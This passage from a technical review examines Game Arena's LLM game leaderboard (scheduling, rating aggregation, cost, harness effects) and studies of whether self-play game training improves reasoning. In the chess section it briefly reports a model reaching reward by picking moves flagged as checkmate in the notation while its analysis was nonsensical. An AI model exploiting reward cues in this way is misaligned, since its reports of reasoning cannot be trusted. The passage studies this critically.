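Here d is the estimated difference in strength, σ is the uncertainty of that difference, and Φ is again the cumulative normal distribution. A pair that has not yet played has a q of 50%. Up to 95%, the pair keeps its full target of T episodes. Above that, the target becomes

T × (1 − x³), where x = (q − 0.95) / 0.05

At 98% confidence, x is 0.6 and x³ is 0.216, so a target of 100 episodes falls to 78. The scheduler then adds 18 episodes if the pair has played 60, and none if the pair has played 78 or more. At 99% confidence, the target is 48. Play can resume if later results lower the confidence.

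The estimate also uses indirect evidence. If A regularly beats B and B regularly beats C, a few games between A and C are enough to settle their order. This greatly reduces the number of games needed but relies on transitivity, so the scheduler could stop too early when C has a style that beats A.

The saving was 61.7% of episodes, which cut the cost of running the models from $3.81 million to $1.44 million. The program counted each episode of the two team games four times, which made its results for those games look more certain than they were, but the saving in the other eight games was similar, at 61.9%. The saving depends on the maximum, which the organisers chose for practical reasons. At the launch, Google promised more than a hundred matches per pair, but the average pair in the new chess ranking has played about 12 games.

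A better test compares the scheduler with simply playing fewer games. Plomecka and colleagues replayed it on the complete chess round robin of 18 models, giving it the recorded result for each game it requested. On average, it used 1,462 of the 6,120 games and put 98.9% of pairs in the same order as the full tournament. Dividing the same number of games equally among all pairs achieved 97.9%. The scheduler also found the same top five in all 200 trials, against 54.5% for equal shares. Its ratings, however, were no closer to those of the full tournament than the ratings from equal shares. The scheduler is therefore a good way to rank the models with fewer games, at least in chess. The organisers have not run this test on games with more luck, such as poker.

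### The leaderboard

The table shows the top ten models and four others. A model's best and worst games are the ones in which it ranks highest and lowest. The last column is the average cost of a turn in US cents, adjusted so that every game counts equally.

| Rank | Model | Rating | 95% interval | Best game | Worst game | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gemini 4 Carbon | 424 | 416 to 432 | Six games (1st) | Dots and Boxes (39th) | 27.74 |
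| 2 | Gemini 4 Argon | 361 | 354 to 368 | Two games (2nd) | Checkers (11th) | 7.24 |
| 3 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 356 | 349 to 364 | Dots and Boxes (1st) | Coin Game (15th) | 13.17 |
| 4 | GPT-6 Astra | 313 | 306 to 321 | Poker (1st) | Dark Hex (18th) | 14.21 |
| 5 | GPT-5.5 | 284 | 277 to 290 | Coin Game (1st) | Four in a Row (16th) | 24.82 |
| 6 | GPT-6.1 Sol | 278 | 272 to 285 | Dots and Boxes (4th) | Dark Hex (19th) | 2.40 |
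| 7 | Gemini 3.8 Flash | 266 | 259 to 273 | Dark Hex (1st) | Lines of Action (17th) | 6.49 |
| 8 | Claude Opus 5 | 248 | 242 to 254 | Four games (6th) | Bargaining (30th) | 17.26 |
| 9 | Claude Fable 5.1 | 232 | 225 to 238 | Poker (4th) | Chess (23rd) | 18.92 |
| 10 | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 228 | 222 to 234 | Chess (7th) | Poker (27th of 28) | 11.31 |
| 13 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 222 | 216 to 228 | Poker (2nd) | Checkers (27th) | 8.25 |
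| 14 | GPT-6.1 Terra | 211 | 203 to 218 | Dark Hex (10th) | Four in a Row (25th) | 1.04 |
| 30 | Claude Haiku 5.5 | 119 | 111 to 127 | Dots and Boxes (14th) | Lines of Action (38th) | 0.23 |
| 39 | GPT-6 Luna | 78 | 69 to 86 | Word Association (30th) | Four in a Row (37th) | 0.13 |

Gemini 4 Carbon leads Gemini 4 Argon by 63 points, which implies an expected score of about 59% against it. Carbon is clearly first, but ratings in the middle of the table are close together. Only 11 of the 38 pairs of neighbours in the full ranking are far enough apart to be ordered reliably from the data.

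The top three models have not played poker, because Game Arena last updated its poker results on 8 October. Leaving out all models with a missing game moves the remaining 26 by at most two places relative to each other, which suggests that the missing games have little effect on the rest of the table. It doesn't show how the top three would do at poker, and Google's earlier models are a poor guide because they rank anywhere from fifth to last.

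### What an average conceals

An expected score of 59% poorly describes how Carbon does against Argon in any particular game. Their ratings for individual games imply 83% at chess and 3% at Dots and Boxes, where Carbon is last of all 39 models. The implied score averages 69% over the other eight games both have played, and including Dots and Boxes lowers it to 61%, roughly halving Carbon's lead.

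Plomecka and colleagues do not explain the result. Carbon wrote about 46,000 tokens per turn in Dots and Boxes, more than twice as much as any other model. It may have hit a time or length limit before giving a move and lost by forfeit. But it also wrote nearly 35,000 tokens per turn in Lines of Action and came first, and Grok 4.7 wrote 66,000 in bargaining without coming last. The game records should show whether Carbon forfeited its games or played them badly. If it forfeited, the combined rating understates how well it plays.

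Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were less than four points apart in an earlier edition of the ranking, with 23 models, but they had different strengths. Opus 5 won most of their board games apart from chess, while Sol won at bargaining and took 118 of their 200 poker episodes. The difference may come partly from how much effort each model puts into a game by default. Opus 5 wrote 1.7 to 2.9 times as much reasoning per turn as Sol in the board games it won, and Sol wrote more than twice as much as Opus 5 in poker and bargaining. Effort is not the whole explanation, because Opus 5 also wrote three times as much in the Coin Game, where they won seven episodes each and drew 26. Giving both models the same token allowance would help separate effort from skill.

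The scheduler also affects the combined ratings. In the earlier example, a model scores 95% against an opponent at chess and 55% at bargaining. The scheduler might stop their chess after seven games but let them bargain 80 times, because they are more closely matched at bargaining. Each chess game has a weight of 1/8,838 and each bargaining game 1/28,326, so bargaining then counts more than three times as much as chess for this pair. The weighted score drops from 75% to 64%, and the rating lead it implies drops from 191 points to 98.

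Plomecka and colleagues found the same effect in a simulation. They removed one model at a time and added it back using a stricter version of the scheduler, drawing its results from its known ratings in each game. The top three models ended 61 to 71 points below their published ratings because they played most of their games against close rivals. That drop is as large as Carbon's lead and far outside the published intervals of about seven points either way. If the stricter rule applied to every model, the leaders would probably fall together, so their order is more reliable than the gaps between their ratings.

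### Six other ways of combining the games

Plomecka and colleagues recalculated the ranking in six other ways: by giving every pair of models equal weight; by giving equal weight to three categories of game (open board games, hidden information and teams); by averaging the expected scores from each game; by averaging the raw win rates; by averaging the ranks; and by pooling all the episodes without weights.

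Depending on the method, between 20 and 31 of the 741 pairs of models changed order, and no model moved more than five places. Five of the six methods kept the same top four. The sixth, which gave the three categories equal weight, moved GPT-5.5 up to fourth and GPT-6 Astra down to fifth. Leaving out any one of the ten games also kept the original four models on top.

The order near the top therefore changes little with the choice of formula. But every version uses the same ten games, half of them board games in which both players can see the whole position. A suite with more negotiation or teamwork might produce a different order, and reweighting the existing games gives only limited evidence of what it would be.

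### Skill profiles

To show more than one number, Plomecka and colleagues give each model a profile of six skills: planning, tactics, spatial reasoning, reasoning about uncertainty, social reasoning and language. They asked 15 AI researchers, none of them involved in the paper, to rate from 0 to 5 how much each game requires each skill. A model's score for a skill is the average over its games of

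(expected score − 0.5) × the game's rating for that skill

For example, chess is rated 4.93 for planning and 0.13 for language, while Word Association is rated 1.22 for planning and 4.56 for language. A model that scores 60% at chess and 40% at Word Association would get 0.19 for planning and −0.22 for language from these two games. In the actual profiles, the expected scores are much closer to 50%, and each skill is then rescaled so that the best model gets 1 and the worst gets 0. A large gap in a profile can therefore represent a small difference in results.

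The raters skipped games they did not know, so the Coin Game and Lines of Action had only three raters each and Dark Hex had four. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance, the raters scored 0.75 overall but only 0.34 for Dark Hex and 0.44 for the Coin Game.

Even if the raters agreed perfectly, ten games could not separate six skills. The games that need the most planning also need the most tactics and spatial reasoning, so a model that is good at one of these skills will appear good at all three. The language score depends almost entirely on Word Association, because no other game has a language rating above 1.14. Claude Opus 5 is not in the current Word Association ranking, so its language score comes mainly from bargaining and poker. Gemini 4 Carbon is at or near the top in all six skills, although it is last in Dots and Boxes, which the raters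 gave 4 out of 5 for spatial reasoning. The skill profiles are a convenient summary of which kinds of game a model wins, but they are weak evidence of its underlying abilities.

### What a higher rating costs

A turn of poker or chess costs far more than a turn of Word Association, so a simple average would mostly reflect the expensive games. Plomecka and colleagues instead divide a model's cost in each game by the average for that game and take the geometric mean of these ratios. A model that costs twice the average in one game and half in another counts as average. They then convert the result into cents per turn.

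For six of the 39 models, no other model is both cheaper and stronger: Gemini 4 Carbon, Gemini 4 Argon, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.1 Terra, Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna. Carbon is rated 63 points higher than Argon but costs almost four times as much per turn. GPT-6.1 Sol costs a tenth as much as GPT-5.5, and their ratings are too close to separate. All six entered after the first edition of the ranking, so the models offering the best value changed completely within a few months. The costs are based on the developers' public prices, so a price cut would change the comparison even if the models played the same.

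### Can games saturate?

Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues call games "evergreen benchmarks" and argue that head-to-head play prevents saturation because the opponents improve along with the models. A relative rating has no maximum score, unlike a test with 500 questions, but there is still a limit to how well a game can be played.

Researchers have solved two of the ten games, meaning they know the result of perfect play from the starting position. Victor Allis showed in 1988 that the first player can always win Four in a Row, and Jonathan Schaeffer and colleagues showed in 2007 that perfect play in checkers leads to a draw. Game Arena has each pair of models play from both sides, so two perfect players of Four in a Row would each win the games they started and score 50%. Two perfect checkers players would draw every game. A later model could be far more capable in general and still not outscore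 them at either game.

Not all the models play Four in a Row perfectly. Carbon's rating implies a score of 62% against Argon, which would be impossible if Argon played perfectly. Carbon might be close to perfect, but the ratings can't show whether it is. The organisers could find out by comparing its moves with those of a program that has solved the game. This would also give them an absolute measure of skill, which the leaderboard lacks.

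Poker has a ceiling too, since nobody can beat an optimal player in the long run. Chess and Lines of Action on the full board remain unsolved and probably leave much more room for improvement. As models approach a ceiling, they become harder to tell apart long before they are equal, because halving the gap between two models roughly quadruples the number of games needed to measure it. Pairs within 40 points already use about 96% of their maximum number of episodes, compared with 16% for pairs at least 500 points apart. Games can therefore saturate, though more slowly than many fixed tests. The organisers can replace a saturated game with a new one, but the combined rating would then measure something slightly different.

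### Google as organiser and entrant

Google runs Game Arena, and its models hold the first two places. Everyone named on *Schedule, Rank, Profile* works at Google DeepMind or Kaggle. The organisers also choose the games, write the prompts and decide when to update the harness. Each of these choices can unintentionally help some models more than others.

A harness update in September 2026 shows how much the harness can affect ratings. Eight of the first 23 models entered again under the new version: five from Anthropic, two from Google and one from xAI. All eight gained at least 21 points, and Claude Opus 4.6 gained the most, 101, although the models had not changed. The ratings of the 15 models that did not re-enter changed by at most 27 points. Changes in the field of opponents may account for part of the gains, but the old harness had probably held back several of Anthropic's models.

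The update is also evidence against deliberate favouritism, since it helped Google's competitors most. The choice of games is further evidence, since it leaves out Werewolf, where a Gemini model came first. Google could still have an unintended advantage if, for example, its developers pay more attention to games that the company uses as a public test.

Outsiders can check much of this. The code and game records are published, and Game Arena runs the models through the same public interfaces that customers use. Repeating the whole ranking would cost more than a million dollars, mostly for poker. But a chess game costs about $8 on average and a bargaining game less than $1, so a university group could afford to replay selected pairs with a different prompt or harness.

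No outside group appears to have published a rerun of the ten-game leaderboard, but a dispute over another benchmark suggests that a rerun with different settings might give different results. In a talk that AI Engineer summarises, a speaker named Kang describes a benchmark that Kaggle had published with an AI laboratory. A competing laboratory objected to the results, reran the benchmark with a feature that compresses long conversations, and reported much better results for its own model. Kaggle had not used that feature for any model. The summary does not say whether the benchmark was part of Game Arena.

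## Whether learning to win games improves other reasoning

A leaderboard shows which models win games, but not whether the ability to win is useful for anything else. The models that scored well at Diplomacy in *Democratizing Diplomacy* also tended to have high ratings on Chatbot Arena, where people vote on answers, but this may be because they are larger or better trained. Researchers can avoid this problem by testing one model, training it on a game and testing it again. The model's size and earlier training stay the same, so any lasting change in its scores must come from the extra training.

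Improvement on tasks outside the game is called transfer. Comparing a model's scores before and after game training doesn't show which part of the training helped. The model may have learned to plan ahead, or it may only have learned to finish its answers and put them where the marking program looks for them. To attribute an improvement to the game, researchers also need to give a second copy of the model the same amount of training on something else. They need several runs of each kind, because the same training with different random numbers produces slightly different models.

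### How a win reaches each move

*SPIRAL* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) trained models by self-play, using the outcome of each game as the main training signal. One model plays both sides. On each turn it reads the position and its role, reasons in writing and gives a move. When the game ends, the winner gets +1 and the loser −1, or both get 0 for a draw. Nobody grades the individual moves or the reasoning.

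The training program first turns each player's result into a credit:

A = R − b

R is the result, and b is a running average of past results for that role in that game. The average is needed because some roles are easier. If the first player at tic-tac-toe has an average of +0.4, a win counts as about +0.6 and a loss as about −1.4. If the second player has an average of −0.4, a win counts as about +1.4 and a loss as about −0.6.

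The program then changes the model's parameters in the direction

Σ A × ∇ log π(y | s)

The sum runs over all the player's turns. π(y | s) is the probability that the model writes the response y in situation s, and ∇ gives the change in the parameters that would raise the logarithm of that probability fastest. Everything the player wrote in that game becomes more likely if A is positive and less likely if A is negative. A blunder in a won game therefore gets the same credit as the winning move. Over thousands of games, however, blunders are more common in losses, so on average they get less credit than good moves. The opponent is the same model, so it improves at the same pace and the games stay close.

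Without the separate averages for each role, the model gradually stopped reasoning before its moves, and its mathematics score fell from 35% to 12%.

### Large gains for base models, small gains for the rest

Liu and colleagues trained models on three small games: tic-tac-toe, Kuhn poker (a simplified poker with three cards) and a trading game in which the players value resources differently. Training took 400 updates of 128 samples each, or about 25 hours on eight processors for the smallest model. They then gave the models six mathematics tests and two multiple-choice tests, GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) and MMLU-Pro (many subjects). For comparison, they trained other copies to imitate 25,000 winning games by a larger model, Qwen3-32B. The table gives the average score on the eight tests.

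| Starting model | Before training | After imitation | After self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 34.0 | 39.7 | 44.5 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 39.5 | 46.1 | 49.6 |
| Octothinker-8B-Base | 25.8 | 27.0 | 33.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.9 | 25.0 | 25.9 |
| DeepSeek-Distill-Qwen-7B | 60.4 | 58.3 | 61.8 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 74.3 | 71.9 | 75.3 |

A ten-point gain from training on tic-tac-toe, toy poker and trading is remarkable, and the result was consistent across three runs with Qwen3-4B-Base. Self-play averaged 44.5 ± 0.5, compared with 39.6 ± 0.4 for imitation.

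The size of the gain depends heavily on the starting model. The first three are base models, trained to continue text but not to follow instructions, and they gained between 8 and 10.5 points. The other three had already been trained to follow instructions, and they gained between 1 and 2. (The averages for Qwen3-4B-Instruct are recalculated from its eight scores because the published averages, 74.1 and 75.9, don't match those scores and make the gain look nearly twice as large.) A lack of room for improvement can't fully explain the smaller gains, because Llama started with the lowest average and gained only two points.

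Results from mathematics training support the same conclusion. Qwen3-4B-Base reached 46.0 when Liu and colleagues rewarded it for correct answers to mathematics problems instead. Adding game training raised this to 46.5 when it came before the mathematics and 48.1 when it came after. The gain from games shrank from 10.5 points to between 0.5 and 2.1, so mathematics training provided most of the same improvement. Even the 2.1 points may come from the additional training rather than from the games. Comparison with a copy given an equally long second round of mathematics would settle this.

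Training on Kuhn poker alone raised the same base model's score to 43.4, nearly the full gain, while training on both Kuhn poker and tic-tac-toe raised it to only 41.3. A three-card game seems unlikely to teach that much new reasoning, so the training probably drew out abilities that the base model already had but rarely used.

Liu and colleagues instead propose that the model learns ways of thinking from the games and applies them to other problems. They had GPT-4.1 label the reasoning in 290 poker games and 46,792 attempts at mathematics problems. Late in training, the model went through the possible cases one by one in 72% of games and 71% of mathematics solutions. It calculated expected values in 78% of games but only 28% of solutions. These figures fit the proposal, but similar percentages in games and mathematics don't show that a habit moved from one to the other. Working through cases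 is useful in mathematics anyway, and a model trained only on mathematics might have reached the same 71%.

### Rival explanations

The most obvious alternative explanation is that the base models learned to follow instructions. Before training, Qwen3-4B-Base won 17.5% of its tic-tac-toe games against Gemini 2.0 Flash, while a program choosing random legal moves won 24.5%. A model can hardly do worse than random through poor strategy alone, so many of its losses were probably due to invalid moves. Its first self-play matches lasted an average of 1.69 moves across the three games, but winning at tic-tac-toe takes at least five. Like some agents in MindGames, the model at that stage evidently won many games because its opponent made an invalid move first.

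The same weakness would lower its scores on other tests. Octothinker scored 22.1% on GPQA-Diamond before training and 33.8% afterwards. Guessing among the four options would score about 25%. Its largest gain, 18.5 points, was on MMLU-Pro, which depends a good deal on knowledge. Tic-tac-toe can teach a model to reach a conclusion and state it in the required form, though not the chemistry or law itself.

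Longer reasoning is a less likely explanation for the gain, because the model wrote 4,061 tokens per move at the start of training and 2,032 at the end. These figures come from games, though, and the length of its answers to mathematics problems may have changed differently. If those answers also became shorter, the model may have improved by finishing more of them before the length limit. Researchers could check this by reporting how many answers were cut off or unreadable before and after training.

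Some base models may also improve under almost any reward. Liu and colleagues cite earlier work on "spurious" rewards, which may strengthen a base model's useful habits even though the rewards don't depend on whether its answers are right. Their evidence against this explanation is that the gains depended on the opponent. A copy that learned Kuhn poker against a fixed Gemini model raised its win rate from 0% to 62.5%, but its average on the eight tests was 33.4, slightly below the untrained model's 34.0. A copy trained on the same game through self-play averaged 43.4.

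This comparison is good evidence that not every reward works. It also clearly shows a model learning to win without improving at anything else the researchers measured. It doesn't quite rule out the spurious-reward explanation, because the copy lost every game early on and so had little to learn from. Training against an opponent that moved at random failed altogether, but the reward was still meaningful, since a better player wins more often even against random moves. The missing control is self-play on the same games with a coin toss deciding who gets the +1.

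### The same amount of training without games

A larger study, *GameSmith* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), includes one of the other missing controls. The researchers had GPT-5 write new two-player games, including one in which completing a line loses and one in which the poker hand closest to a target value wins. A second model wrote its own program from the same rules, and the researchers rejected a game if the two programs ever gave different results. Together with the three games from 2025, there were 29 families of games.

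In training, the model first imitated the moves and written reasoning of Qwen3-32B, then played against itself. With so many variants, it played each one too rarely for a running average to be reliable. Li and colleagues therefore calculated b by giving equal weight to the other results for the same variant in the current batch and a prediction based on the variant's rules and size.

Other copies imitated the same teacher on logic, spatial and mathematics problems, with the same number of tokens. The table gives average scores on 13 tests of mathematics, knowledge, logic and keeping track of objects.

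| Starting model | Before | Imitation: non-game problems | Imitation: three original games | Imitation: 29 families | 29 families, then self-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 45.5 | 60.8 | 60.6 | 62.5 | 64.9 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 53.5 | 67.2 | 68.4 | 70.3 | 73.1 |
| Mistral-Nemo-Instruct | 43.1 | 53.7 | 42.7 | 47.9 | 48.8 |
| GLM-4-9B | 54.3 | 61.8 | 62.7 | 65.1 | 65.4 |

Most of the improvement comes from imitating a stronger model, and non-game problems work nearly as well as games. For Qwen3-4B-Base, imitation on the 29 game families added 17 points and imitation on non-game problems added 15.3. Games added 1.7 to 3.3 points more than non-game problems on three models, but 5.8 points less on Mistral-Nemo, which gained nothing from the three original games. The improvement leveled off after about 1,000 recorded games, as one would expect if the model were picking up a way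 of reasoning rather than many new skills.

There is some evidence that the games themselves matter. With the number of recorded games held constant, Qwen3-4B-Base averaged 59.1 with four families of games and 63.5 with 23. It also did better at mathematics after imitating games (45.7) than after imitating the non-game problems (40.6), even though 43% of those problems were competition mathematics. Li and colleagues suggest that the new poker and trading games help because they require arithmetic.

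Learning from wins and losses added little. In the table, self-play improved on imitation by 0.3 to 2.8 points. With the running averages from 2025, the change ranged from a loss of 0.6 points to a gain of 1.9. The self-play scores come from selected stages of training and the imitation scores from the end, which favours self-play. Two self-play runs that differed only in how they set one weight, which should hardly matter, were 1.6 and 1.7 points apart in two of three comparisons, so the smaller gains could easily be noise.

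A further control removed the teacher's reasoning and kept only its moves in the required format. All four models scored much worse, with Qwen3-4B-Base falling to 28.8. Li and colleagues found that these models had learned to answer immediately, without reasoning first. The answer format alone therefore doesn't produce the gain, but this control doesn't test the more plausible version of the format explanation, in which a base model learns to reason, stop and then answer.

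The two studies also report different scores for the untrained model. On the same 500 mathematics problems, Qwen3-4B-Base scored 73.4% in the 2025 study and 63.2% in the 2026 study. After imitating the three original games, it scored 73.4% in the 2026 study, the same as the untrained model's score in the 2025 study. Differences in prompting and marking can evidently change a base model's score by ten points, twice what self-play added on this test in 2025. Comparing trained copies within one study is therefore safer than comparing a trained copy with the untrained model.

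Other work from 2026 moves further from a plain win-or-loss reward. *Stratagem* (2026) argues that final results can't distinguish reasoning that transfers from tricks that work in one game, so it adds rewards for abstract reasoning and for reasoning that develops during play. It reports substantial gains, especially in competition mathematics, but these may come from the reward for abstract reasoning and have little to do with winning. In *Self-Play Search Distillation for Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026), a model learns from a search that ranks the alternatives to each move. Qwen3-4B-Base's win rate on unfamiliar games rose from 15% to 45%, but the benefit varied between models.

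### Where transfer stopped

Training on a single game makes it easier to see what carries over. *lmgame-Bench* (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on simplified versions of Sokoban, in which the player pushes boxes onto targets, and Tetris. Both are single-player games, so the experiment tests learning from a game's score rather than from beating an opponent. The model had already learned to follow instructions, which removes one of the main doubts about the base models.

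| Test | Before | After Sokoban | After Tetris |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban, same size as in training | 11.3 | 24.2 | 13.3 |
| Tetris, one type of block | 9.0 | 17.6 | 49.5 |
| Blocksworld, text | 64.7 | 64.1 | 66.2 |
| Blocksworld, one-dimensional | 17.9 | 32.7 | 21.5 |
| Blocksworld, two-dimensional | 9.0 | 29.5 | 15.2 |
| WebShop (finding products in a simulated shop) | 7.0 | 19.1 | 13.4 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 89.5 | 89.0 | 89.0 |
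| BIRD (database queries) | 25.0 | 17.5 | 19.8 |

Training on either game improved play at the other and helped with some planning tasks. Neither game helped with mathematics, though the model had little room to improve, and both made it worse at database queries. In Blocksworld, a puzzle about rearranging blocks, training on Sokoban more than tripled the model's score on the two-dimensional version but made no difference to the text version. If the versions differ mainly in how they present the blocks, part of the gain may come from reading grids better rather than planning better. Better grid reading wouldn't explain the gain in WebShop, which is the best sign here of a more general improvement. Training a copy of the model for as long on a multi-step task that isn't a game would show whether the games were responsible.

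### When the model doesn't learn the game

Learning a game can improve a model's other reasoning only if the model learns the game. In *Can Large Language Models Develop Strategic Reasoning?*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025) tried to teach chess to three models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. A model wrote eight answers for each of 19,200 puzzle positions, and the training program reinforced the answers that scored above the average of the eight. One version of the training rewarded only the best move, while the other gave partial credit based on a chess network's estimate of the chance of winning after each move.

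Partial credit generally worked better than an all-or-nothing reward, from which two of the three models learned nothing. But every model levelled off at 25% to 30% of puzzles solved, while a chess program rated 1800 solves 66.5%. Training the models to imitate 1,000 examples of o3's reasoning before the reward training made their explanations more thorough but did not improve their moves.

Hwang and colleagues blame a lack of chess knowledge. When they gave the untrained models a position and one to five moves and asked for the resulting position, no model ever answered correctly. The best model chose the better of two moves 53.7% of the time, barely above chance. In their view, rewards strengthen what a model can already do, and these models' training data contained far more mathematics than chess. The model in *ChessArena*, which was trained on chess discussions and recorded games before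 its reward training, fits this view.

Some of the models' progress may have come from reading the move notation rather than from learning chess. The prompt listed the legal moves in standard notation, which marks a check with a plus sign and a checkmate with a hash. In one published example, the model says the black king is in the centre when it is in the corner, then correctly picks the move marked as checkmate. The reward depends almost entirely on the move, so a nonsensical analysis that ends in the right move scores about as well as a sound one. Without the list, the models learned nothing useful, and they did much worse with a notation that lacks these marks. The cause could be the missing marks or, as the researchers suspect, that the second notation was rare in the models' earlier training. Testing the standard notation with the marks removed would help separate these explanations.

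The experiment tested the models only on chess, so it is not direct evidence against transfer. It used small models and only one pass through the positions, and the leading models of late 2026 play far better chess. Still, it shows that a model rewarded for good moves can lack a working understanding of the board, and such a model has learned little that it could apply to other problems.

### Tasks that have no final score

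All the transfer in these studies is between tasks whose results can be checked. A mathematics problem has a correct answer, and WebShop scores the model's purchase. Much of what people ask of a model can't be checked this way, such as advice on whether to change careers, a plan for a research project or a fair summary of a dispute. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their tests were mainly academic.

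Better mathematics scores after game training would be some evidence that a model also plans projects better, since mathematics and planning both require working through alternatives. But in a project the model must also decide which alternatives are worth considering and what counts as success, while the rules of a game determine both. Poor mathematics scores wouldn't prove that game training is useless for such tasks, because negotiating or bluffing might teach the model something about other people that mathematics tests don't measure.

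Game training could also teach habits that are unhelpful elsewhere. The trading game in these experiments is scored only by wins, draws and losses, as Game Arena's bargaining is, so a model could learn to neglect deals that benefit both sides. It might then give worse advice in real negotiations, and this would not be visible in its mathematics scores. Whether this happens is an open question, but the same kind of experiment could answer it. Researchers would take a model that already follows instructions, train one copy on games and another on mathematics for the same length of time, and give both the same open-ended tasks. Experts would then compare the answers without knowing which copy wrote each one. Because experts' judgments vary, the study would need many tasks and several experts for each.
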